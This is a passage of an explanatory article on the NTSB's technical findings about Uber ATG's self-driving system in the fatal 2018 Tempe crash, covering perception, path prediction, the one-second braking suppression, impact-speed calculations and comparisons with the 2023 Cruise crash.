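# The NTSB's technical findings on Uber's automated driving system in the 2018 Tempe crash

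## What was Uber testing in Tempe, and what happened on the night of the crash?

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) built and tested the system. In the driver's seat was an Uber ATG employee, the vehicle operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent twenty months on the case. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the fullest account of what the car sensed and did. An automated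 driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. "Developmental" means that Uber ATG was still building this one and expected it to make mistakes.

### The crash

According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018, the operator left Uber's garage at 9:14 p.m. to run an established test route. A little under 20 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted her that it was disengaging. She took manual control, recorded the event on a tablet and switched the system back on. It then drove without interruption for 19 minutes.

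At 9:58 p.m. the car was on its second lap, heading north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand of two through lanes. The road was dry and lit by street lights; five of the six lamps near the site were working when police arrived. The car had just accelerated from 35 mph to about 44 mph because the speed limit had risen to 45 mph. Herzberg was walking east from the broad landscaped median with the bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, at Curry Road. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to use it, although a decorative brick pattern there looked like a footpath. Investigators could not determine how she had reached the median.

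The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 10 feet from the median kerb and the car was about 350 feet away. The ADS kept tracking her until the collision, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The car had gradually slowed to 39 mph by the time it hit her. The NTSB attributes this to a right turn the ADS had planned at Curry Road, and found that the system did not slow down in response to her. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. Herzberg died at the scene; the operator was unhurt.

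### The car, the route and the operator

According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber ATG used its Tempe centre to run test vehicles in autonomous mode and keep improving the software. The centre had 40 test vehicles, 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors. Until November 2017, some of the cars also carried Uber customers.

The route was an 11.2-mile loop through downtown Tempe that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. The operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber ATG allowed the system to drive at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, but not on highways, and in most weather except heavy rain or snow. It did not restrict driving in the dark. Testing on a dry 45 mph road at night was therefore within the company's limits.

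The ADS could start only on routes that Uber ATG had already mapped. Staff made each map by manually driving a sensor-equipped car along the route and recording lane markings, kerbs, traffic signals, signs, slopes and buildings. The map also gave the system its speed limits and permitted lanes. On later trips, the ADS compared its sensor data with the map to locate the car. The map covered only the fixed parts of the street, so the system had to detect everything that moved, including pedestrians, as it drove.

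It had three main kinds of sensor for that work:

- One lidar, mounted on the roof, measured distance by timing reflected laser light. It covered the full circle around the car to a range of more than 100 metres (328 feet).
- Eight radars did the same with radio waves, alternating between a narrow scan that reached 180 metres and a wider one that reached 65 metres.
- Cameras around the car supplied images for detecting and classifying objects and for reading traffic lights.

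The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report that investigators prepared before the final one, gives the number of cameras as ten, but the cameras it lists add up to eleven, which is the final report's figure. According to the same document, the near-range cameras and the car's twelve ultrasonic sensors were not in use. This is very unlikely to have mattered, because those sensors reached about 5 metres, a distance the car covered in a quarter of a second.

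While the ADS drove, the operator had to monitor both the road and the system, with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, and take control if a collision threatened. She also had to "tag" unusual events, such as a stopped school bus or an odd manoeuvre by the car, on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber ATG had split this work between two people, one in the driver's seat and one beside her with a laptop. After installing the tablet, it gave both jobs to a single operator.

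### From detecting an object to braking for it

Any automated driving system has to get from raw sensor signals to a movement of the wheel or the brakes, and it does so in stages. Twelve days before the crash an Uber engineer, Ranney (2018), in *Inside a Self-Driving Uber*, set out the company's software as a line running from sensors through perception, prediction, planning and controls to the vehicle. The NTSB's description of the system fills in what happened along that line:

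1. Detect. Lidar, radar or a camera registers an object near the car.
2. Classify. The software combines the sensors' output and labels the object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which means unknown.
3. Track. The software stores the object's successive positions. This tracking history makes it possible to estimate how the object is moving.
4. Predict. The software forecasts where the object will go, using the tracking history and a "goal", the movement it assumes for an object of that class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the usual goal is to continue along the lane.
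5. Plan. The mapped route supplies the car's initial plan. If an object's predicted path crosses the car's own, the software changes the car's speed or direction.
6. Brake. The controls carry out the plan. Most changes are gentle, and in Uber's system a separate set of rules governed emergencies.

The stages overlap and repeat many times as new measurements arrive, but each depends on what the earlier ones have produced, so detection alone does not protect anybody. If there is a bicycle in the lane to the left of the car, the car should drive past if someone is riding it up the road, but slow down at once if someone is pushing it across. The bicycle may be in the same place at a given instant in both cases, and the system can tell them apart only by the classification, the tracking history and the assumed goal. A system that gets those wrong can detect a person 350 feet away, more than five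 seconds before reaching them, and still not plan to brake.

The car had two separate systems that could apply the brakes, Uber's ADS and Volvo's City Safety. City Safety was a factory-fitted driver-assistance system that could warn a driver of an imminent collision (forward collision warning) and brake by itself if the driver did nothing (automatic emergency braking). It could respond to pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. It worked normally when a person drove the car, but Uber ATG had arranged for it to switch off whenever the ADS took control, so only Uber's system was active on the night of the crash.

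### The NTSB and its evidence

Congress charged the NTSB with determining the probable causes of transport accidents and recommending ways to prevent more of them. Its finding of a "probable cause" is a judgement about safety. The agency does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil actions for damages.

The NTSB has about 400 employees for some 2,500 investigations a year, and it makes up the shortfall by bringing in outside organisations as "parties". According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties contribute technical expertise, check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose findings, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They may not send lawyers. In the Tempe case, the parties were Uber ATG, Volvo's parent company and its US arm, and the Arizona Department of Transportation. An Uber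 ATG executive and a Volvo technical adviser worked with the NTSB's investigator in the group that examined the automation.

Uber also supplied the most important evidence. It gave investigators the data that the ADS had recorded on the trip and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered and how the car had moved. Investigators used this to assemble a timeline of the last ten seconds. They could check part of it against the Volvo's factory-fitted control modules, which had separately recorded the moments around the impact. Where the two sets of data overlapped, the NTSB found the figures for the car's motion consistent.

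That check supports the speeds in the timeline, but it doesn't cover the classifications and predicted paths, which existed only in Uber's software. The Volvo module that would have logged the driver-assistance functions recorded nothing about them because they were off. Investigators therefore relied on data from the company under investigation to answer the central question of how the ADS classified Herzberg. The Volvo recorders cannot confirm these data, but Uber ATG seems unlikely to have altered them in its favour, because they are so unfavourable to the company.

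### The preliminary and final reports

The NTSB published a four-page preliminary report in May 2018 and adopted the final report in November 2019. The NTSB warned in the preliminary report that later work would supplement or correct it, and it did. Press accounts written at different times draw on one report or the other, so their figures and explanations do not match.

| Point | NTSB, preliminary (May 2018) | NTSB, final (November 2019) |
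|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph | 5.6 seconds before impact, at 44 mph |
| First classification | Unknown object | Vehicle |
| ADS recognises an emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Threshold for emergency braking | Deceleration above 6.5 m/s² | Deceleration above 7 m/s², or a rate of change of deceleration (jerk) above 5 m/s³ |
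| Why the ADS did not brake hard | Emergency braking "not enabled" under computer control | A one-second delay, then no hard braking because it could no longer prevent the collision |
| Alert to the operator | None in the design | A sound 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Lighting where Herzberg crossed | Street lights did not illuminate it directly | Street lights lit her path well enough for the operator to see her |

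The change from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds is small, since the car travelled about 6 feet in that tenth of a second. It mainly helps show which report an article relies on. The new account of the braking matters much more. The final report describes a conditional rule that included "action suppression", the one-second period during which the ADS withheld planned braking after it detected an emergency. The preliminary report does not mention action suppression, and someone who had read only that report would conclude that Uber had simply switched emergency braking off.

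Early coverage also confused the two braking systems. Fortune (2018) reported that the system recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but that Uber disables Volvo's automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The preliminary report gives that reason for disabling emergency braking by Uber's own system. It mentions the shutdown of Volvo's functions separately and gives no reason for it. The article thus presented the disabling of Volvo's system as the reason Uber's did not act. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, a later story that drew on the NTSB's more detailed findings, gives the time as 1.2 seconds and focuses on the failure to identify Herzberg and predict her path.

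The two reports agree on the condition of the equipment. The ADS recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. Technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and investigators who inspected the car's brakes, lights, suspension and electrical systems found no defect that could have affected its performance. Fault messages cover problems such as a failed sensor or a data recording error. They would not reveal a poor rule that the software was following correctly, so their absence does not mean that the system performed well. Because no breakdown explained the collision, the NTSB's technical findings concern how Uber ATG had designed the system to work.

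## Why did the system never predict that she would cross?

The ADS tracked Herzberg for 5.6 seconds. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it determined that she was not in the car's way. That was correct for her position at each moment, but the system failed to predict where she would be when the car arrived. For most of that time, it had little or no tracking history on which to base a prediction, and it assigned her either no goal or the wrong one.

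### What the ADS recorded

The table follows the NTSB's final report. Radar made the first detection, and lidar supplied every later classification. Each entry applied until the next one. "Static" means the ADS predicted that the object would stay where it was.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
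| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
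| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The ADS predicted that the unknown object would stay still, so it planned to steer around it on the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, the ADS dropped that plan because it detected a bicycle fully in the car's path and classified the situation as an emergency, which triggered a separate set of braking rules. Even then it had not predicted that she would cross. She had already walked into the lane, and the ADS predicted a path for the bicycle in the lane where it had detected her.

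The NTSB does not explain in any detail why the labels kept changing, saying only that identifying objects is challenging for any ADS. The cameras probably contributed little to the earlier labels, since Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact.

### Three rules that combined

Three of Uber ATG's design rules turned these unstable labels into a failure to predict her path:

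- When the ADS changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.
- The ADS gave no goal to an object it had labelled "other". It treated the object's current position as fixed and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- The ADS did not give pedestrians a goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk.

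There was some reason for each rule. The NTSB notes that the ADS could not determine the general direction of travel of an object it had failed to identify. The crosswalk rule made forecasting simpler. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that the same past movement can lead to several futures, and that models that rely on traffic rules have fewer of them to consider. The NTSB gives no reason for discarding the history, but one plausible reason is that a new label can mean the tracker has picked up a different object, which would make the old positions misleading.

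The radar had estimated Herzberg's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her at 5.2 seconds, the ADS treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine. For the next second it classified her as "other" and therefore treated her as static. When it reclassified her as a "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, it again had no history for her. By 3.9 seconds that label had lasted long enough for the ADS to predict movement, but it predicted that she would travel up the left through lane like a car. The label then switched back and forth for more than a second, and at each change the ADS lost her history and treated her as static again.

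The NTSB's description of the rules doesn't account for every entry in its table. For example, when the system newly classified the object as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, it treated it as static, but when it did so again at 1.2 seconds, it immediately assigned it a goal. The NTSB cautions that path prediction was complex and drew on numerous factors that the table leaves out.

### Why a stable label did not help

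Settling on a label probably would not have been enough for the ADS to predict the crossing. It kept the label "bicycle" from 2.6 seconds before impact until 1.5 seconds before impact, when it changed the label to "other". That was longer than it had held any earlier label, yet for almost all of that time it predicted that the bicycle would continue along the left through lane.

That forecast is reasonable for a bicycle being ridden up the road, but Herzberg was pushing hers across it. In that time she covered about 6 feet, nearly half the width of the lane. The ADS was by then using tracking history again, so it had some evidence of this sideways movement, but the assumed goal seems to have outweighed that evidence. A stable "vehicle" label would probably have failed too, because the usual goal for a vehicle was also to follow its lane.

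The lost history therefore explains only part of the failure. The ADS also needed to give enough weight to an object's observed movement when it conflicted with how objects of that class usually move.

### What her movement alone would have shown

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough calculation of how much the ADS could have predicted without any label. The road was 51 feet wide at the crash site. Its two through lanes were each 13.6 feet wide and its bicycle lane was 4 feet wide, which leaves 19.8 feet on the median side, where the left-turn lanes were forming. The left through lane therefore began about 20 feet from the median kerb, and the car's lane began about 33 feet from it.

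Herzberg was about 10 feet from the kerb at 5.6 seconds and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. This gives:

- Walking speed: 9.8 feet ÷ 1.7 seconds = 5.76 feet per second.
- Time to cross the left through lane: 13.6 feet ÷ 5.76 feet per second = 2.36 seconds.
- Entry into the car's lane: 3.9 − 2.36 = about 1.5 seconds before impact.

The ADS recorded her as partly in the car's path at exactly that point. At the same speed, she would have been about 9 feet into the lane at the time of the collision, slightly right of its centre. This fits the damage to the car, which was slightly towards the passenger side.

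The close match is partly luck, because the starting figures are approximate. A walking speed of 5 feet per second would put Herzberg in the car's lane 1.2 seconds before impact, and 6 feet per second would put her there 1.6 seconds before impact. The exact speed does not change the conclusion that a collision was predictable. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 243 feet away and, at its current speed, would have arrived in 3.7 seconds. If Herzberg kept walking in a straight line, she would be in its lane from about 2.4 to 4.7 seconds after that moment. Extending the two paths would have shown a collision, whether the object was classified as a pedestrian, a bicycle or unknown.

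A forecast that she would cross would have been uncertain, because people stop, turn back or speed up. But it would have needed only positions that Uber's sensors had measured, since investigators took her movements from the ADS's own data.

### Could the system recognise a jaywalker?

According to many accounts of the crash, Uber's car could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. One passage in the final report supports them, where the NTSB writes that the ADS failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian, or to forecast her path properly, because she was crossing "at a location without a crosswalk". That suggests the ADS used the presence or absence of a crosswalk to classify her.

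Two other passages in the same report contradict the claim that the software could recognise pedestrians only at crosswalks. The NTSB says in its analysis that the ADS could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It says in its description of the software that the ADS might still predict a midblock crossing from a pedestrian's observed velocity if it continually detected the person and classified them as a pedestrian.

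The earlier NTSB *Vehicle Automation Report* helps to explain the confusion. Its version of the disputed sentence says that the ADS failed to predict "her goal as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist". The missing crosswalk plausibly explains the wrong goal, but the final report's shorter wording makes it seem to explain the wrong label as well. The passage is loosely written in any case, since it says that the ADS first classified Herzberg as "other", although the table just above it shows that radar first classified her as a vehicle.

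The crosswalk rule probably affected the prediction of Herzberg's path but not her classification. The ADS could recognise a jaywalker and could sometimes predict that one would cross, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure the person's movement. It never gave Herzberg that label. WNYC's headline, that the SUV did not recognise a jaywalking pedestrian, is accurate about that night but not about the system in general.

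This was a fragile way to handle a common event. Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day on the stretch of road around the crash site, which has no pavements, though a nearby musical event may have raised the total. The operator in the crash and several colleagues told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber ATG had trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, so it clearly expected people to cross away from crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed the risk that the software would fail to predict such crossings.

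### What Uber ATG changed

Before resuming tests on public roads in December 2018, Uber ATG changed the ADS to keep all of an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to predict its path from those positions and the possible goals of the new class. The ADS could also now assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Uber ATG reported that the revised software predicted Herzberg's crossing in a simulation of the crash.

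Keeping the history was probably the more important change for a case like this one. A goal of crossing helps only if the ADS has labelled the person a pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe. A continuous history would have been available under any label, but the software would still have had to weight it above the goal of following a lane. The NTSB does not say how the new version balanced the two. It is also unclear whether the crash prompted the changes to path prediction, since Uber ATG had already been planning some technical changes.

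### Was the fault in perception or prediction?

In Tempe, the perception component's labels and the prediction component's forecasts were both wrong. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the crash to show why it is hard to tell which component was responsible. The wrong forecasts might have come from a flaw in the prediction component or from the wrong labels it received. They also raise the possibility that the planning component was not ready for jaywalkers. In their view, the record alone is not enough to identify the component responsible.

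Their solution is to rerun a crash in a simulator and replace one component's output with the correct answer, which the simulator already has. If the collision no longer happens, that component was the cause. The tool first makes everything except planning perfect. If the car still crashes, planning is at fault. Otherwise, the tool tests perception, prediction, control and localization (working out where the car is) one at a time. It identified the faulty component in every case where the researchers had inserted a fault, and in all eight real bugs they reconstructed, seven of which were in planning.

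Wan and colleagues did not run the tool on the Tempe crash, but one can work through its test by hand. With perfect perception, the ADS would have labelled Herzberg a pedestrian throughout, kept her tracking history and possibly predicted the crossing from her speed. With perfect prediction, it would have forecast the crossing despite the changing labels. Either replacement might have prevented the collision, so both components could count as the cause. The published procedure tests perception before prediction and stops at the first component whose replacement prevents the collision, so it would probably identify perception as the cause.

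The difficulty comes from assuming that only one component is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that two independent faults are very unlikely to contribute to the same violation, but the faults in Tempe were not independent. Discarding the history did harm only when a label changed, and a changing label would have mattered much less if the ADS had kept the history.

Prediction seems more at fault than classification. Developers have to expect some wrong labels, especially from an experimental system, but Uber ATG's rules made the forecast depend on correct ones. The system had the measurements needed for a better forecast. Planning seems less at fault because it produced a workable route around an object that was predicted to stay still, although a more cautious planner might have slowed the car for an unidentified object beside its lane.

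### The Cruise crash and later research

A robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also lost track of a pedestrian before hitting her in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan struck the woman first and knocked her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one heavily redacted.

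Cruise's system started tracking the woman 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her and correctly predicted that she would cross its lane. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The system lost track of her 2.0 seconds before the robotaxi's impact, and it classified and tracked her only intermittently from then until 0.3 seconds before impact. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have avoided contact. The system sent its steering and braking commands about half a second later, in response to occupied space ahead rather than to a pedestrian it was tracking. Koopman describes this as behaviour consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby.

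In both crashes the system failed to fully use what its sensors had already recorded about a person, but for different reasons. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's tracking history under a deliberate rule while she walked steadily across an open road. Cruise's software correctly identified a pedestrian, then lost track of her after a violent collision abruptly changed her movement. Cruise's system also treated an unidentified obstacle ahead as a possible vulnerable person and braked for it, whereas Uber's treated an unknown object as stationary and tried to steer around it. The San Francisco crash is therefore evidence that tracking was still fragile five years later, but not that Cruise had repeated Uber's design.

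*ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) found related weaknesses in Apollo and Autoware, two widely used driving systems. Such systems drop any sensor frame they can't process within a time limit, which is 100 milliseconds at ten frames per second. When the researchers altered lidar data to produce extra detections, detection slowed by up to 11.5 milliseconds on average and the share of dropped frames increased by 9%. The missing frames caused significant errors in predicted paths, because the forecasts depended on objects' past positions.

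*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that most forecasting models are also trained on cleaner histories than they will receive on the road. Real trackers miss people, misjudge their positions and sometimes confuse one person with another. The paper's method attaches an uncertainty estimate to each past position, with a larger estimate when the detection is imprecise or when several detections could be the same person. This made forecasts more accurate on pedestrian videos, but the method does not try to recover a person's history after the tracker has switched identities. Such a switch is the closest equivalent to what happened in Tempe, where the system treated Herzberg as a new object each time it changed her label.

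## Why did the car not brake once it recognised a collision?

The ADS recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, after changing labels and wrong forecasts had used up most of the available time. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph and had about 22 metres (73 feet) left. It did not brake hard because Uber ATG's separate rule for emergencies required the ADS to wait for one second, and then ruled out hard braking because braking could no longer prevent the crash.

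### The emergency rule

Uber ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. Deceleration of 7 m/s² takes nearly 16 mph off a car's speed every second. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

The same two figures limited how hard the ADS could brake. According to the NTSB, it handled an emergency as follows:

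1. The ADS starts action suppression. For one second it withholds planned braking while it checks that the hazard is real and calculates another path, or until the operator takes over.
2. If the hazard remains after that second and the operator has not taken over, the ADS works out whether braking within both limits can still prevent the collision.
3. If so, it brakes as hard as the limits allow.
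4. If not, it sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually. It does not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

Under this rule, hard braking would have been rare. A situation counted as an emergency only if avoiding a collision already required more braking than the limits allowed, and after another second without braking it would normally require even more. The ADS could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had eased during that second, for example if the car ahead had sped up, or if its first estimate had been wrong. If an obstacle stayed in the way, the ADS would give an alert and slow the car gently.

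Herzberg's crossing became an emergency because the ADS recognised it so late. It was unlike the NTSB's examples of emergencies, in which a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly or a pedestrian darts out from behind something. From about 44 mph, the car needed roughly 40 metres to stop within both limits, so the ADS had to recognise the danger a little over two seconds before impact. At that point it still classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would continue up the next lane.

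### The last 1.2 seconds

During the one-second action suppression, the car covered about 18.7 of the remaining 22.3 metres. When suppression ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 40.5 mph and about 3.5 metres from Herzberg. The ADS could not prevent the collision within its limits, so it sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which disengaged the system.

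The car slowed by 2.7 mph during the suppression period, but this was for the right turn, under a plan the ADS had made 3.6 seconds before impact.

The ADS planned a slowdown in response to the pedestrian, but it may never have started. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The recorded speed fell more steeply in the 0.18 seconds before that, by 1.5 mph, but the interval is too short to settle the question.

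### How much braking could have helped

The recorded speeds can be used to estimate roughly what earlier or harder braking would have achieved. If a car travelling at speed *v* brakes at a constant deceleration *a* over a distance *d*, its final speed is √(*v*² − 2*ad*). When the ADS recognised the emergency, *v* was 19.3 m/s and *d* was 22.3 metres. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed the car over that distance to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 7.8 m/s (roughly 17.5 mph).

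With a jerk limit the deceleration has to build up first, so the car loses less speed. The table compares several cases.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediately at 7 m/s², but only after suppression ended | 37 mph |
| From 1.2 seconds, up to 7 m/s², jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| From 1.2 seconds, up to 7 m/s², jerk limited to 20 m/s³ (Uber ATG's later limit) | 23 mph |
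| From 1.2 seconds, immediately at 7 m/s² | 17.5 mph |
| From 1.2 seconds, immediately at 0.92 g | Stops about 1.6 metres short |

These figures assume that the brakes respond instantly and that the car's grip on the road is constant. The cases that start at 1.2 seconds also leave out the gentle slowing already under way for the turn. Including it would reduce the 35 mph figure to about 30 mph.

The calculation also leaves out Herzberg's movement. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, long enough for her to walk another 2.5 feet. That might have changed where the car hit her, or possibly prevented the collision.

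The last case assumes average braking of 0.92 g, which Tempe police found the car could achieve on that stretch of road. The car would have stopped in 20.7 metres, with 1.6 metres to spare. It was covering that spare distance in less than a tenth of a second, so braking even a tenth of a second late would have led to a collision.

Templeton (2018), in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, made an early and more optimistic estimate that hard braking would have stopped the car inches from the pedestrian or let it just touch her. Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, had only the preliminary report and assumed a speed of 38 mph. He had the right distance to the pedestrian, 22 metres, but the car was travelling at 43 mph and would have needed about 28 metres to stop with the same braking.

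The jerk limit therefore mattered as well as the suppression. If Uber ATG had removed the one-second wait and allowed braking to soften an impact, but kept the jerk limit at 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because its deceleration would not have reached 7 m/s² in time. Raising the limit to 20 m/s³ would have reduced the 35 mph figure by about another 12 mph, to 23 mph. An impact at 23 mph has a little over a third of the energy of one at 39 mph, which would probably have improved her chances, though she might still not have survived.

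At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around an unknown object. If it had recognised the danger then and immediately braked at 7 m/s², the car would have stopped with less than a metre to spare.

### The case for holding back the brakes

Uber ATG told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the ADS might detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car perform an unnecessary, extreme manoeuvre. The concern was reasonable because experimental systems make many such mistakes. Templeton points out that sudden braking can hurt people who are not wearing seat belts or are holding hot drinks or laptops, and that a vehicle close behind may run into the car. Gentle braking carries few of these risks, so a system can use it when a hazard is much less certain.

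Uber's own crash record weakly supports the concern. Its test vehicles had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, but the NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

Ordinary vehicles provide clearer evidence that false braking can be a serious hazard. In 2023 NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation into reports that Daimler trucks were braking automatically with nothing in front of them. When it moved to a more detailed analysis, its file listed 347 reported incidents, 24 of them involving crashes or fires. These are reports rather than confirmed defects.

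Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that, according to some Uber employees, the company had turned off emergency braking features partly to impress its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April 2018. According to Business Insider, Khosrowshahi and Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber ATG, later played down its reporting on the division and implied it was not factual.

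The two explanations are compatible, because fewer false alarms would make a ride both safer and smoother. In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, Templeton argues that a smooth ride is a worthwhile goal only once a company has made sure that pursuing it does not significantly compromise safety. He thinks leaving hard braking to a human can be acceptable during testing if that person is competent and alert.

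False alarms justify some caution about braking, but not the same response to every emergency. Templeton argues that false alarms become less common as an object gets very close, so at some point the car should brake. He also suggests requiring more certainty before braking when another vehicle is close behind, and less when the road behind is clear.

The ADS could instead have started braking while it checked the hazard. One second of braking within the 5 m/s³ limit would have slowed the car by less than 6 mph, and the ADS could have released the brakes if the alarm proved false.

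*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) presents the crash as a badly handled trade-off between the speed and accuracy of a decision. It attributes the problem to sensors giving conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was ahead. That does not fit the NTSB's timeline, in which lidar alone supplied every classification after the first. The trade-off better describes action suppression, in which the car covered more than 80% of the remaining distance during one second of checking.

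### No alert when suppression began

Action suppression was supposed to give the operator time to take control. The NTSB describes her as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency, yet the ADS did not alert her when it started suppressing braking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that the system alerted the driver as it suppressed braking, but the NTSB's final report contradicts this.

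Uber ATG relied on the operator to intervene if a collision was imminent, but not if the system had misclassified something. She had to make that judgement, but the ADS did not alert her that it had detected an emergency or that it was suppressing braking.

The risk of false alarms is also a weaker argument against a warning sound than against hard braking, because an unnecessary beep does not cause a rear-end collision. However, operators might learn to ignore the sound if false alarms are frequent.

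An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have helped only if the operator had reacted very quickly. If she had braked as hard as the road allowed, the impact speed would have been roughly 25 mph had she started half a second after the alert, and about 36 mph had she taken a full second. She looked up without any alert about 0.2 seconds after the ADS recognised the emergency, and still reacted too late. An immediate alert would therefore probably have made little difference that night, but it could have mattered in an emergency that the ADS recognised sooner.

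### What the NTSB concluded about the rule

The NTSB partly accepted Uber ATG's reasoning, saying that briefly suppressing a planned movement may be technically reasonable in a developmental system because false alarms are to be expected. It objected more strongly to combining this delay with a design that did not brake hard when braking could lessen the impact but not prevent it. It believed the combination reduced safety.

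In its formal conclusion, finding 5, the NTSB criticises the part of the design that "precluded braking in emergency situations only when a crash was unavoidable". This is awkwardly worded. The NTSB means that when the ADS calculated that it could not prevent a crash, it would not brake hard even to make the crash less severe, and that this made testing on public roads more dangerous. The NTSB does not condemn the one-second delay itself in this finding.

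"Unavoidable" here means unavoidable within Uber ATG's limits. To stop before the point of impact, the car would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² from the moment the ADS recognised the emergency. That was above the system's limit of 7 m/s² but below the 9 m/s² the car could achieve on that road.

The system's failure to brake to soften the impact probably made little difference by itself in Tempe, because the suppression delay had already used up the distance in which braking would have helped. When suppression ended, even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to 37 mph.

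At about 43 mph, a stationary obstacle counted as an emergency only when the car was roughly two seconds away or less, so a one-second wait used up at least about half of the time left before impact. This suggests a stronger criticism of the delay than the NTSB made.

### What Uber ATG changed

Uber ATG first shortened the action suppression delay to less than a second and tested the effect, then eliminated the delay. By the time the company resumed testing on public roads, the ADS could also brake in an emergency even if this would only make a crash less severe. The jerk limit had risen from 5 to 20 m/s³, which allows braking to reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. The NTSB mentions no change to the 7 m/s² braking limit. If that limit still applied, the new rules would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe to about 23 mph, but the ADS would still have had to recognise the collision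 earlier to prevent it.

Uber ATG reported that the changes had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own account and covers only speeds up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Within the new braking limits, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 31 metres from 44 mph, so at the lower speed the ADS has more time to identify an object before it needs to brake hard.

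Uber had also changed other parts of the software, including path prediction, which may itself have reduced false alarms. As of August 2019, it was still testing only at 25 mph or below, so it had no road results for the new braking rules at the speeds it had allowed in Tempe.

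## What would have prevented the crash, and what did the NTSB call its cause?

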